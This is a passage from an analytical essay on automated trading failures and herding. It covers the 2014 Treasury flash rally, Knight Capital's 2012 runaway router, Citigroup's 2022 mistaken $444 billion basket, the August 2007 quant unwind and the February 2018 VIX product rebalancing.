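According to the joint report, more than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. were at least 60% away from 2:40 prices. They involved over 300 securities, including many exchange-traded funds, and many of the orders came from small investors. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

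The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to the Associated Press. This spared many investors from absurd prices, but it also showed that firms had been right to fear cancellations. The exchanges set the cutoff at 60% from the earlier price, so someone who had sold at 55% below that price had to accept the loss, while a trader who had bought at 65% below it lost the bargain. Anyone deciding whether to supply bids during the crash had to guess where the cutoff would be.

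E-mini market makers, unlike those in shares, have no duty to quote. The contract's order book became dangerously thin, but its price never came near a cent. The duty to quote in shares had therefore provided little protection, since a firm could meet it without offering a usable price.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Four years later, a similar event occurred in the opposite direction in the Treasury market, one of the most heavily traded in the world. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury, the annual return from buying it at the current price, moved over a range of 37 basis points but closed only 6 basis points below the previous day's level. Since 1998 it had moved over a wider range on only three days, all with major policy news.

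The only notable news that morning was a slightly disappointing retail sales figure at 8:30. Judging by past reactions, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield by 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. At 9:33, with no new information, it began to fall again from 2.02%. It reached 1.86% six minutes later, then rose back to 1.99% by 9:45. A bond's price rises as its yield falls, so market makers faced a wave of buying, then a wave of selling.

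Staff of the five agencies obtained records of trades and orders, with the participants' names, from the main platforms for Treasuries and Treasury futures. They compared 15 October with 16 other days, four of them volatile. The records did not cover trades that dealers made directly with customers, a large part of the market.

Principal trading firms and bank-dealers did most of the trading. "Principal trading firm" is the Treasury market's official term for a firm that trades its own money almost entirely by program, and many are high-frequency traders. Bank-dealers are banks that trade with customers as well as for themselves, and they still do more by hand. The U.S. Treasury report found that the two groups reacted very differently in the 12 minutes after 9:33.

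| | Principal trading firms | Bank-dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading in the ten-year note as its price rose | 73.5% | 21.4% |
| Share as the price fell back | 62.3% | 33.6% |
| Share of orders at the three best prices as the price rose | About 80% | Under 15% |
| Size of their standing orders | Much smaller than usual | Smaller, but never a large part of the book |
| Gap between their bids and offers | Stayed narrow | Widened a great deal |
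| Presence on both sides of the book | Roughly balanced | At times few or no offers to sell |

Trading never stopped, and volume ran at six to ten times its usual level. But between 9:30 and 9:45, the amount on offer in the order book for the ten-year note was about 20% of its average for that time of day. Most of that decline came in the hour after the retail sales release, before the sharpest price moves. Just as the swing began, someone placed two market orders to buy 3,000 and 2,100 ten-year futures contracts, worth roughly $300 million and $210 million. Orders of that size were not unusual on other days, but this time traders did not fully replace the offers that these and similar orders used up.

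As prices rose, principal trading firms sold to buyers through their standing offers and also bought heavily at the market price, so their combined position barely changed. One set of programs was making markets, and another was trading in the direction of the price. The staff examined individual programs and found that the purchases mostly made existing positions larger. If market-making programs had again run into their inventory limits and bought to hedge, the purchases would have reduced their positions.

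Some firms ran more than one of these programs, and the programs traded with each other. These self-trades made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year note as its price rose, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days. They also accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of buying over selling at the market price. A self-trade transfers no risk to anyone else, but other traders see it as an ordinary purchase. The staff could not tell whether self-trading had helped push the price up.

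As in the E-mini, traders could see only the ten best prices on each side of the futures order book. As the price of the 30-year contract rose, some large sell orders waiting at higher prices came into view, and at 9:39 the price began to fall before it had reached most of them. Programs that watch the balance of visible orders might have reacted. That would bear on the argument over Navinder Sarao's fake orders, but a single coincidence in a different market is weak evidence.

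The staff found no single cause. Investors who had bet on higher interest rates were buying to close their positions, which helps explain the strong reaction to the retail sales figure. But no group's position changed enough between 9:33 and 9:45 to account for the swing.

### Whether the fast traders withdrew

TBAC's *Treasury Market Functioning* (2021), a presentation by a committee of financial firms that advises the US Treasury, says that principal trading firms "tend to pull back" under stress. It cites October 2014 and March 2020, and specifies that in 2014 the firms reduced the size of their orders. This is milder than the common claim that fast traders vanish when the market needs them.

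That description is accurate for 2014, when these firms did not withdraw. They traded more than usual, supplied most of the order book and kept their spreads narrow. In the futures market, the average spread was 1.2 ticks, compared with 1.05 on quiet days. By contrast, the bank-dealers at times had almost nothing for sale.

But the firms' high share of the book makes it hard to see how much they had cut back. They supplied 80% of a book that had shrunk to one-fifth its normal size, so their orders amounted to only about 16% of a normal book. Someone buying a small amount would have paid nearly the usual spread and might have noticed nothing wrong, but a buyer of $100 million of ten-year notes, a large but not unusual order, would have had to pay prices far above the best offer. A supervisor who relied on spreads or trading volume would have missed the problem too.

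The same distinction holds for the E-mini in 2010. High-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% on the previous three days to 29% on the day of the crash, but total volume more than doubled, so the number of contracts they traded rose by more than three-quarters. Many market makers in individual stocks did stop quoting that afternoon. Some high-frequency traders kept trading those stocks throughout, but high-frequency traders as a group were net sellers while the broad market was falling.

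Group figures can also hide what particular firms did. In October 2014, some participants switched off their automatic quoting and traded manually or by telephone, even though automated trading increased overall. Ten of the 37 principal trading firms active in Treasury notes and bonds did 94% of the group's trading in those securities, so two or three of them could have reduced market depth for everyone by posting smaller orders.

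## Dormant code and unchecked output: Knight Capital

In the crashes of 2010 and 2014, most trading agents did what their owners had designed them to do, but market conditions made the results harmful. Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012, however, came from a fault within the firm. On an ordinary morning, one of its programs completed 212 small customer orders and then kept trading. Within 45 minutes, it built up positions that cost Knight more than $460 million.

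The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order that sets out the SEC's findings. Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

### Nine years without symptoms

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Some of that business ran through SMARS, a program that took customers' orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) could still start it.

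In 2012, Knight's engineers wrote new code so that customers could take part in the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. They reused the Power Peg flag to mark the orders and meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time.

| Date | What Knight did | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left the code in SMARS | None |
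| 2005 | Moved the function that counted the shares already traded, and did not retest Power Peg | None, because Power Peg was not running |
| From 27 July 2012 | Installed the new code but missed one of eight servers | None, because the exchange's scheme had not opened |
| 1 August 2012 | Received customer orders with the flag set to "yes" | The eighth server started Power Peg |

Reusing the flag made the missed server dangerous. A new flag would not have triggered the old code on that server, and some customers would probably just have missed the new scheme for a morning.

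One technician installed the code, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work. The firm installed the code on a few servers at a time, but this could not expose the mistake because customers had no reason to send orders for the scheme until it opened.

### Why the orders never stopped

The SEC did not publish Knight's code. This sketch follows its description.

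```
when a customer's order arrives with flag = "yes":
    on the seven updated servers:  run the new retail code
    on the eighth server:          run power_peg(order)

power_peg(order), before 2005:
    filled = 0
    while filled < order.quantity:
        traded = send_child_order()
        filled = filled + traded

power_peg(order), after 2005:
    filled = 0
    while filled < order.quantity:
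        send_child_order()
        # the counting now happens elsewhere, so filled stays at 0
```

Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and each child order buys 100. In the first version, `filled` rises to 100, 200 and then 300, so the loop ends after three child orders. In the second version, `filled` stays at 0, so the loop never ends. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers had received all their shares but did not pass this information to SMARS.

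The 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

Trading on this scale moved prices against Knight. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading, and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight did more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that the stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4%, while those it sold heavily fell by about as much. Prices took a day to recover, and for over a week large investors paid more to trade.

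Knight's own orders had therefore moved prices against it, raising them as it bought and lowering them as it sold. The loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions and four times the firm's profit for 2011. Getco, a rival, agreed to take over Knight in December 2012.

### The checks that did not stop it

Knight's first warnings began at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system started sending staff automatic e-mails about orders for the new scheme that customers wanted to trade early. The system sent 97 of these e-mails, which referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set them up as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

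Once trading began, the simplest safeguard would have been to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight checked for mistaken orders at several earlier points, but had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges. At seven trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each, SMARS would have completed a customer's order for 500 shares in under a second. A rule that cut off any order at ten times the requested number of shares would have stopped trading on that order after about seven seconds. The rule would have worked whatever the cause of the excess, so the engineer who wrote it would not have needed to know that Power Peg existed.

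Knight limited the prices of its orders to within 9.5% of the best bid or offer at the time a customer's order arrived. But this limit did not cover orders that customers sent before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Even where the limit applied, it did not cap the number of shares.

The unwanted positions collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, and they eventually reached more than 3,000 times the limit. The orders continued because Knight had not connected the account to a pre-trade limit, which automatically blocks orders before they reach the market.

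Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing at the open on PMON, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after trades had happened and could not block new ones. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but SMARS had nothing similar.

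According to INSEAD Knowledge, officials on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor also noticed the unusual trading and warned Knight that it was the source, but the firm did not stop it.

### Old code, new orders

Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an emergency. Its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market and the firm lost an average of $10 million a minute. They made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This brought back the version containing Power Peg, and those servers began to do what the eighth was doing. The SEC does not say when this happened or estimate how much of the loss it caused.

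Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a web operations engineer, suggests that going back to the last working version is an unsurprising response to a bad update. But the old code had been safe on 31 July only because nothing set off Power Peg. On 1 August, customers' orders were arriving with the flag that triggered it switched on, and the engineers restored the old code without dealing with the flag.

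A change in the agent's own inputs, a rare setting on customer orders, triggered the failure. Power Peg had been in SMARS, with its counting function disconnected, during the fund losses of 2007, the financial crisis of 2008 and the flash crash of 2010, and none of that turmoil had activated it. Replaying the worst days in market history would therefore not have revealed the fault, but sending one order with that setting to a copy of each server would have.

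A firm can stop a program without understanding what is wrong with it. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) draw on 189 interviews with people in financial markets between 2017 and 2020. They report that the trading firms they studied generally had a kill switch, which stops an agent from sending orders and cancels its outstanding ones.

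Min and Borch also warn that precautions by individual firms can make a market less stable, as happened when market makers paused together on 6 May 2010. Disconnecting SMARS would have carried much less risk, because it handled only about 1% of trading in US-listed shares.

### Repairs that fitted only the last accident

Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011, that also began with wrong inputs. The firm used test data for a weekend trial of its disaster recovery systems. When the market opened on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to produce automatic quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

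Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to one system, but they could not stop a router from sending too many orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". The firm had not asked whether it could block mistaken orders from any of its systems.

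Knight's formal 2011 review of its safeguards had a similar weakness. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what might happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. Daniel Hawke, head of the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers must examine every component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013).

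Kitchen Soap argues that the SEC's findings should not be read as an explanation of the accident. A regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules required, and a list of failures does not explain why people's choices seemed reasonable at the time. Hindsight also makes the errors look worse. The essay asks whether readers would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if the firm had lost only $1,000. It adds that electronic trading has no independent accident investigator like the one in US aviation.

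The objection is fair about people's decisions. The SEC does not report how many other automatic e-mails staff received that morning, so it is hard to know how easily they could have spotted the 97. The only reason it gives for the 2005 code change is that Knight wanted to use the counting function in another application. But these gaps do not cast doubt on the account of what the software did.

Kitchen Soap also argues that more review would probably not have guaranteed safety. It cites Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher who led a review of the Space Shuttle's code in 1992. NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain that code, yet the reviewers still found worrying gaps. This strengthens the case for checking a program's output, which can limit the damage from faults that reviewers have missed.

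### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Ten years after Knight's failure, Citigroup had many more automatic checks on its trading in London, and they stopped most of a far larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. At nearly $7,700 a unit, that made a basket worth $444 billion.

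Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank a total of about £62 million. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the basket through Citigroup's systems. The trader checked the basket's value, but a data feed was down, and the software used −1 instead of the index price. The box the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed to match the intended sale. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total.

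A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override. One of these concerned the basket's total value but gave no figure because of the missing data. A last window showed that the remaining orders were worth $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

This may have been a habit. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a smaller incident in November 2020, after which a trader on the same desk indicated that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

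| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits that traders could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation, including parts of suspended orders | 283 | $1.4 billion |

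Automatic checks blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. The execution algorithm also limited the damage by spreading each order over the day according to the stock's usual trading pattern. A schedule based on past volume avoids the feedback that could speed up the fund's program in the 2010 flash crash.

Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sale.

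Citigroup limited the value of each order but not the total value of a basket, and this was the main gap in its controls. An order for a single stock could be worth up to $2 billion, and the 291 orders that got through averaged nearly $700 million. Like Knight, Citigroup already had a suitable control elsewhere in the firm. Its equivalent desk in New York had limited the total value of a basket since 2013. By 2022, that limit was $4 billion, and the FCA found that a similar limit in London would have prevented the incident.

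Staff had weakened another control, which suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. They raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May, the control suspended only eight orders.

The people monitoring the trades did not catch the mistake. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As prices fell, that desk phoned colleagues and checked news services to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader found the mistake by chance, while looking at a risk screen for another purpose, and cancelled the sale, which had lasted just under 14 minutes. The second team's warning e-mail went out 20 minutes after the cancellation.

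### A safeguard that was off for four months

An earlier fault at Citigroup, also in the PRA's notice, resembles Knight's more closely. In January 2021, the business asked its engineers to switch off some checks in the bank's order router because another system already performed them. Because of a bug, the change also disabled the router's price and volume checks and its protection against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months. A disabled check sends no alerts, just like a working check that has found nothing wrong.

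In May, a client sent an order for a single stock, and the router began sending about 600 orders a second to the exchange. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup. By the time the bank's staff cancelled the client's order, the router had generated 1,066,493 orders.

The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its controls one system at a time, without following a trade through every system involved. Knight's failure also involved a gap between systems, since one part of its software had recorded the customers' orders as complete while SMARS was still trading on them.

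## Herding: similar strategies that sell together

The investment funds that lost heavily in August 2007 held similar positions, and when somebody began to sell, the sales reduced the value of what the others held. Unlike Knight and Citigroup, these funds probably had no fault that an engineer could have found inside one firm.

Herding means that many agents take the same action at about the same time. It has several causes, which call for different remedies.

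| Cause | How the trades come to coincide | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Traders see others selling and assume that bad news is coming | Large sellers announce in advance that they are selling for reasons unrelated to news |
| Shared signals | Programs draw the same conclusion from the same data or model | A wider range of data and models |
| Shared holdings, or crowding | One fund's sales lower the prices of assets that other funds own, and the losses make those funds sell too | Less borrowing, smaller positions and better information about what others hold |
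| Shared risk rules | Traders with different opinions reach similar limits on losses or volatility together | Different limits and slower selling |

The causes often combine. Funds that use the same data tend to buy the same shares, and so tend to reach their loss limits on the same day.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Portfolio insurance was an early case of a risk rule shared by many investors. Pension funds and other large investors used it to limit their losses by selling shares or index futures as the market fell and buying them back as it rose.

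In a simplified version, a fund with $100 million tries to stay above a floor of $80 million. It keeps three times the difference, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices drop by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million, only $14 million above its floor. It can now hold only $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million of the $54 million it has.

One fund could do this without trouble, but such strategies covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written by a member of the presidential task force on the crash. If all that money had followed the simplified rule, a 10% fall would have required sales of $12 billion to $18 billion. Those sales would have pushed prices down further, which would have required more sales.

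On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* concludes that portfolio insurance made the crash faster because early losses led to further selling. The CFTC's *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) instead attributes the crash to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions. The CFTC's full report argues that the supposed spiral of losses and selling could explain at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices.

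The CFTC is surely right that something else started the fall, because portfolio insurers sold only after prices had dropped. It is harder to establish whether their selling then made the fall much deeper. The CFTC had an interest in the answer because it regulated the futures market that critics blamed.

### Three days in August 2007

The funds that lost money in 2007 were mostly "market-neutral". They bought shares their models ranked highly and sold short an equal value of others, meaning they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore have had little effect on them.

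The funds keep their trades secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, using the daily returns of US shares. Each day the strategy buys the previous day's losers and sells short the previous day's winners. Its position in share i is

w(i) = −(1/N) × (R(i) − R(m)),

where N is the number of shares, R(i) is the share's return the day before and R(m) is the average return of all the shares.

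Suppose four shares returned +3%, +1%, −1% and −3% yesterday. For every $100 the strategy invests on each side, it sells short $75 of the first share and $25 of the second, and buys $25 of the third and $75 of the fourth. If the first share then falls by 1%, the fourth rises by 1% and the others don't change, the strategy makes $1.50, but it loses $1.50 if the first rises by 1% and the fourth falls by 1% instead.

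On most days the strategy profits, because share prices tend to move back after heavy buying or selling pushes them too high or too low. It works rather like a slow market maker. But when a large fund sells over several days, the same shares keep falling, and the strategy keeps buying them too early. Its losses are therefore a useful sign of a liquidation that outsiders cannot see directly.

The table shows Khandani and Lo's results. In the basic version, purchases and short sales each equal the fund's own capital. In the leveraged version, each is four times that capital, so positions total eight times capital. The last column compounds the leveraged returns, assuming that the fund resets its positions to eight times its remaining capital each day.

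| Date | Basic return | Leveraged return | Value of $100, leveraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.56 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.62 |

A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have ended Friday with about $84, and one that closed them all would have stayed at $75. Cutting risk after a loss, though normally prudent, made a temporary loss permanent here, and the extra selling deepened the losses of funds that had not yet cut their positions.

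The simulation captures the pattern of that week, though real losses varied widely. Khandani and Lo collected newspaper reports that showed one Renaissance Technologies fund down 8.7% for the month so far, one Highbridge fund down 18%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund down more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Such moves should never happen by the usual statistics, so it is more likely that the statistics were wrong, because they came from a period when no large rival had been forced to sell.

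### What points to a liquidation

Khandani and Lo infer that somebody rapidly sold at least one large market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against funds with similar positions, which then reduced those positions too. Khandani and Lo call this the unwind hypothesis and base it on several pieces of indirect evidence.

The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, while the simulated strategy was losing heavily. A market-neutral fund closing its positions would produce that combination, because it sells some shares and buys back others. Ordinary bad news or a general rush out of shares would not. The losses were also worst in several groups of medium-sized companies. These would suit such funds best, because the largest companies' shares offered the strategy little profit and the smallest companies' shares were hard to trade in quantity.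 Friday's rebound suggests that selling pressure had moved prices temporarily, since prices should have stayed at their new levels if investors had changed their minds about what the companies were worth.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They ranked shares by each of five measures that quantitative funds commonly use, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. If funds were closing positions based on those measures, the shares at the top and bottom of each ranking should have traded unusually heavily, and they did. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares, whereas they had always explained less than 5% before July.

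The follow-up also used trade records to revise the starting date. It identifies a burst of liquidation on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. A simulated market-making strategy that traded every few minutes also lost money that week, which suggests that real market makers cut back when funds most needed buyers.

This is good evidence that funds were liquidating portfolios of this type, but weaker evidence that one forced seller set off the rest. Khandani and Lo did not see any fund's trades or loans, and they acknowledge that several managers might have chosen to reduce their borrowing at about the same time, without realising how many others held the same shares. In 2007, they assumed that people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by the time of the follow-up they thought that even the participants might have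 known only part of it.

### How the funds became crowded

Competition had been making the strategy less profitable for years. Before trading costs, its average daily return in the simulation fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. A fund with total positions of twice its capital in 1998 would have needed nearly nine times its capital to earn as much in 2007. Khandani and Lo calculated these ratios rather than observing them, but the ratios explain how a crowded strategy can keep earning steady returns while it becomes more dangerous.

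Testing the simulated strategy on the crisis of August 1998 would have made it look safer than it was. Russia defaulted on its debt that month and several bond-trading funds lost enormous sums, most famously Long-Term Capital Management, but the simulated strategy was unaffected. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then traded both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, that less money followed such strategies, and that funds borrowed less. The conditions of August 2007 were rare even in a trading history that included 1998.

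They also use a thought experiment to show that a model can fail in this way without being wrong. Every US share has an identification number. Suppose many funds buy the shares with odd numbers and sell short those with even numbers. The rule has no economic meaning, but if one large fund closes its positions, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered shares rise, and the other funds using the rule lose money. A brilliant rule would fail in the same way if enough funds had adopted it.

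Funds can end up with the same positions without copying one another. They study the same historical prices and company accounts, find the same patterns, and often measure risk with the same commercial software. More disclosure of funds' combined holdings could help each fund see how crowded its positions are. Agreeing to borrow less would be harder, because any fund that broke the agreement would earn higher returns while benefiting from the safer market created by the others' restraint.

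### Opposite bets, same trade: 5 February 2018

The funds lost together in 2007 because they held similar positions, but on 5 February 2018 investors with opposite positions traded in the same direction because they followed the same rule.

The VIX measures how much the prices of stock options imply the S&P 500 will move over the next month. Some exchange-traded products promised investors twice the daily change in VIX futures. Others promised the opposite of the daily change, so their investors gained when volatility fell. The firms running these products had to adjust their futures positions every day to keep the promised ratio. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) explains why a jump in volatility made the firms running both kinds of product buy futures. The example below starts with $200 million in each product and a 10% rise in the futures.

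| | Product that doubles the change | Product that reverses the change |
|---|---|---|
| Futures position at the start | $400 million bought | $200 million sold short |
| Gain or loss | +$40 million | −$20 million |
| Assets afterwards | $240 million | $180 million |
| Futures position before adjusting | $440 million bought | $220 million sold short |
| Position needed for the next day | $480 million bought | $180 million sold short |
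| Adjustment | Buys $40 million | Buys $40 million |

In general, a product with assets A that promises L times the daily change in the futures price must buy L(L − 1)·A·r of futures after that price rises by a fraction r. L is 2 for the first product and −1 for the second, so L(L − 1) is 2 for both.

The products adjusted their positions just before 4:15 p.m., when they published their daily values. Other traders knew this, and some seem to have started buying futures at about 3:30 to profit from the coming demand. The higher price forced the products to buy even more. At 4:08, traders exchanged 115,862 VIX futures contracts in one minute, about a quarter of the market. One of the reverse products, XIV, lost 84% of its value and soon closed.

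Dealers who sold VIX futures to the products hedged by shorting E-mini futures, which also put downward pressure on share prices. The S&P 500 fell by about 4% that day, and the VIX had its largest one-day rise since the 1987 crash.

The products had only about $4 billion in assets at the end of 2017. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, notes that volatility in interest rates and currencies rose much less, as one would expect if the VIX market itself was part of the cause. In the BIS analysis, the VIX rose much further than a model of expected volatility could explain. Claudio Borio, then head of the BIS's monetary and economic department, compared the episode with portfolio insurance in 1987, according to Central Bank News (2018). The evidence for a mechanical cause is unusually good in this case because the products' rules and the timing of their trades were public.

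More recent claims of algorithmic herding are less well supported. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) give the example of August 2024, when Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% in one day after a modest change in interest rates. The speed and size of the fall fit their explanation, but they offer no trading records, and the two studies they cite in support were published years earlier, in 2014 and 2017. Leveraged investors closing similar positions by hand could have produced the same fall.

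### Whether diversity of opinion would help

The events of February 2018 suggest that differing opinions offer little protection when traders share a risk rule. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested this in a simulated market where AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Some agents shared views because they used the same model. Many also followed rules to sell shares automatically when volatility or losses passed a limit.

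Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Spreading clients across more model providers changed this figure by just 0.2%. Combining varied limits, slower selling and a cap on the agents' share of trading reduced it by 63%. Varying the limits worked best for rules based on volatility, and slower selling for rules based on losses.

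These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. In the simulation, shared views did little harm to the market as a whole because they mostly moved money from one share to another. The crisis of August 2007 was of this kind, and funds suffered severe losses while the S&P 500 was rising. A supervisor who used Kohli's measure could conclude that shared views were harmless and miss the next such crisis.

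### How many independent traders there are

A market with a thousand traders may behave as if it had only a few. If N traders' decisions have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent traders is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means that one trader's decision doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their decisions always match. It is negative when traders tend to do the opposite of one another. The formula gives the number of independent traders whose average decision would vary as much as the actual group's. With 1,000 traders and a correlation of 0.1, that number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

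Suppose each of the 1,000 traders buys or sells one contract with equal probability. The last column shows the typical gap between the numbers of contracts bought and sold, measured by its standard deviation.

| Average correlation | Effective number of traders | Typical gap (contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 707 |

A correlation of 0.1 between these traders makes the gap that market makers must absorb ten times as large, though it would be hard to notice by comparing any two of them. Adding traders hardly helps, because the effective number of independent traders can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, a million traders are equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

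The formula treats all traders as equal in size, and very different markets can have the same average correlation. An average of 0.1 might mean that all the traders have a slight tendency to make the same trades, or that about 316 of the 1,000 always act identically while the rest act independently. In the second case, a supervisor could do far more good by finding the 316 than by encouraging variety in general.

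### Why calm days understate the danger

The correlation in the formula usually comes from past trading, mostly on calm days. It is too low for a crisis because calm markets don't trigger many of the rules that make traders sell together.

In a simple example, 100 funds each independently buy or sell one unit a day for 249 days. On day 250, prices fall far enough to trigger the same loss limit at every fund, and each sells 10 units. Over the first 249 days, the correlation between their trades is about zero and the effective number of funds is about 100. Including day 250 raises the correlation to 0.29 and cuts the effective number to between three and four, though on that day alone it is one.

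Khandani and Lo found a similar effect in actual returns. They compared 13 indexes of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, from April 1994 to December 2000. Leaving out one of the 81 months, August 1998, noticeably lowered the correlations between the indexes.

Correlation can also rise when nobody hits a limit or changes strategy. Suppose each trader's decision depends partly on common news and partly on private reasons, which normally account for nine-tenths of the variance. The correlation between traders is then 0.1. If the common news becomes three times as powerful, its variance rises ninefold and equals that of the private reasons, so the correlation becomes 0.5. The 1,000 traders who counted as 10 independent traders now count as two.

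### When herding does no harm

The best evidence that correlated programs can be harmless comes from the currency market. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues studied trading among the dollar, euro and yen in 2006 and 2007 on EBS, the main platform for those currencies. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer placed each order, so they did not have to guess which trades were automated.

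One study judged how similar trading programs were by how often they traded with one another. If computers post 30% of the quotes and accept 30% of them, random matching would put computers on both sides of 9% of trades. Identical programs with identical speed would never trade with each other, because they would all want to buy or all want to sell at the same time. In the euro-dollar market, computers traded with each other less than random matching predicts on every day of the sample. The same was true of the other two currency pairs on nearly every day.

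Volatility did not rise as a result. Days with more computer trading tended to be more volatile, but volatile days might attract more computer trading. To separate the two effects, Chaboud and colleagues used the share of trading floors equipped for automated trading, which firms could not change from one day to the next. Computer trading then no longer appeared to increase volatility. In the euro-dollar market, a typical month's growth in computer trading would have lowered annual volatility from 6.82% to 6.72%, and most estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

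Some common strategies bring prices into line. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 115 yen, a euro should cost 161 yen. If it costs 161.10 yen instead, programs can profit by selling euros for yen, then using the yen to buy dollars and the dollars to buy back euros. The more programs do this, the sooner the gap closes, and they stop trading on it once it has closed. In a later version of the study, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2013) found that such gaps became rarer when programs' trades were more alike.

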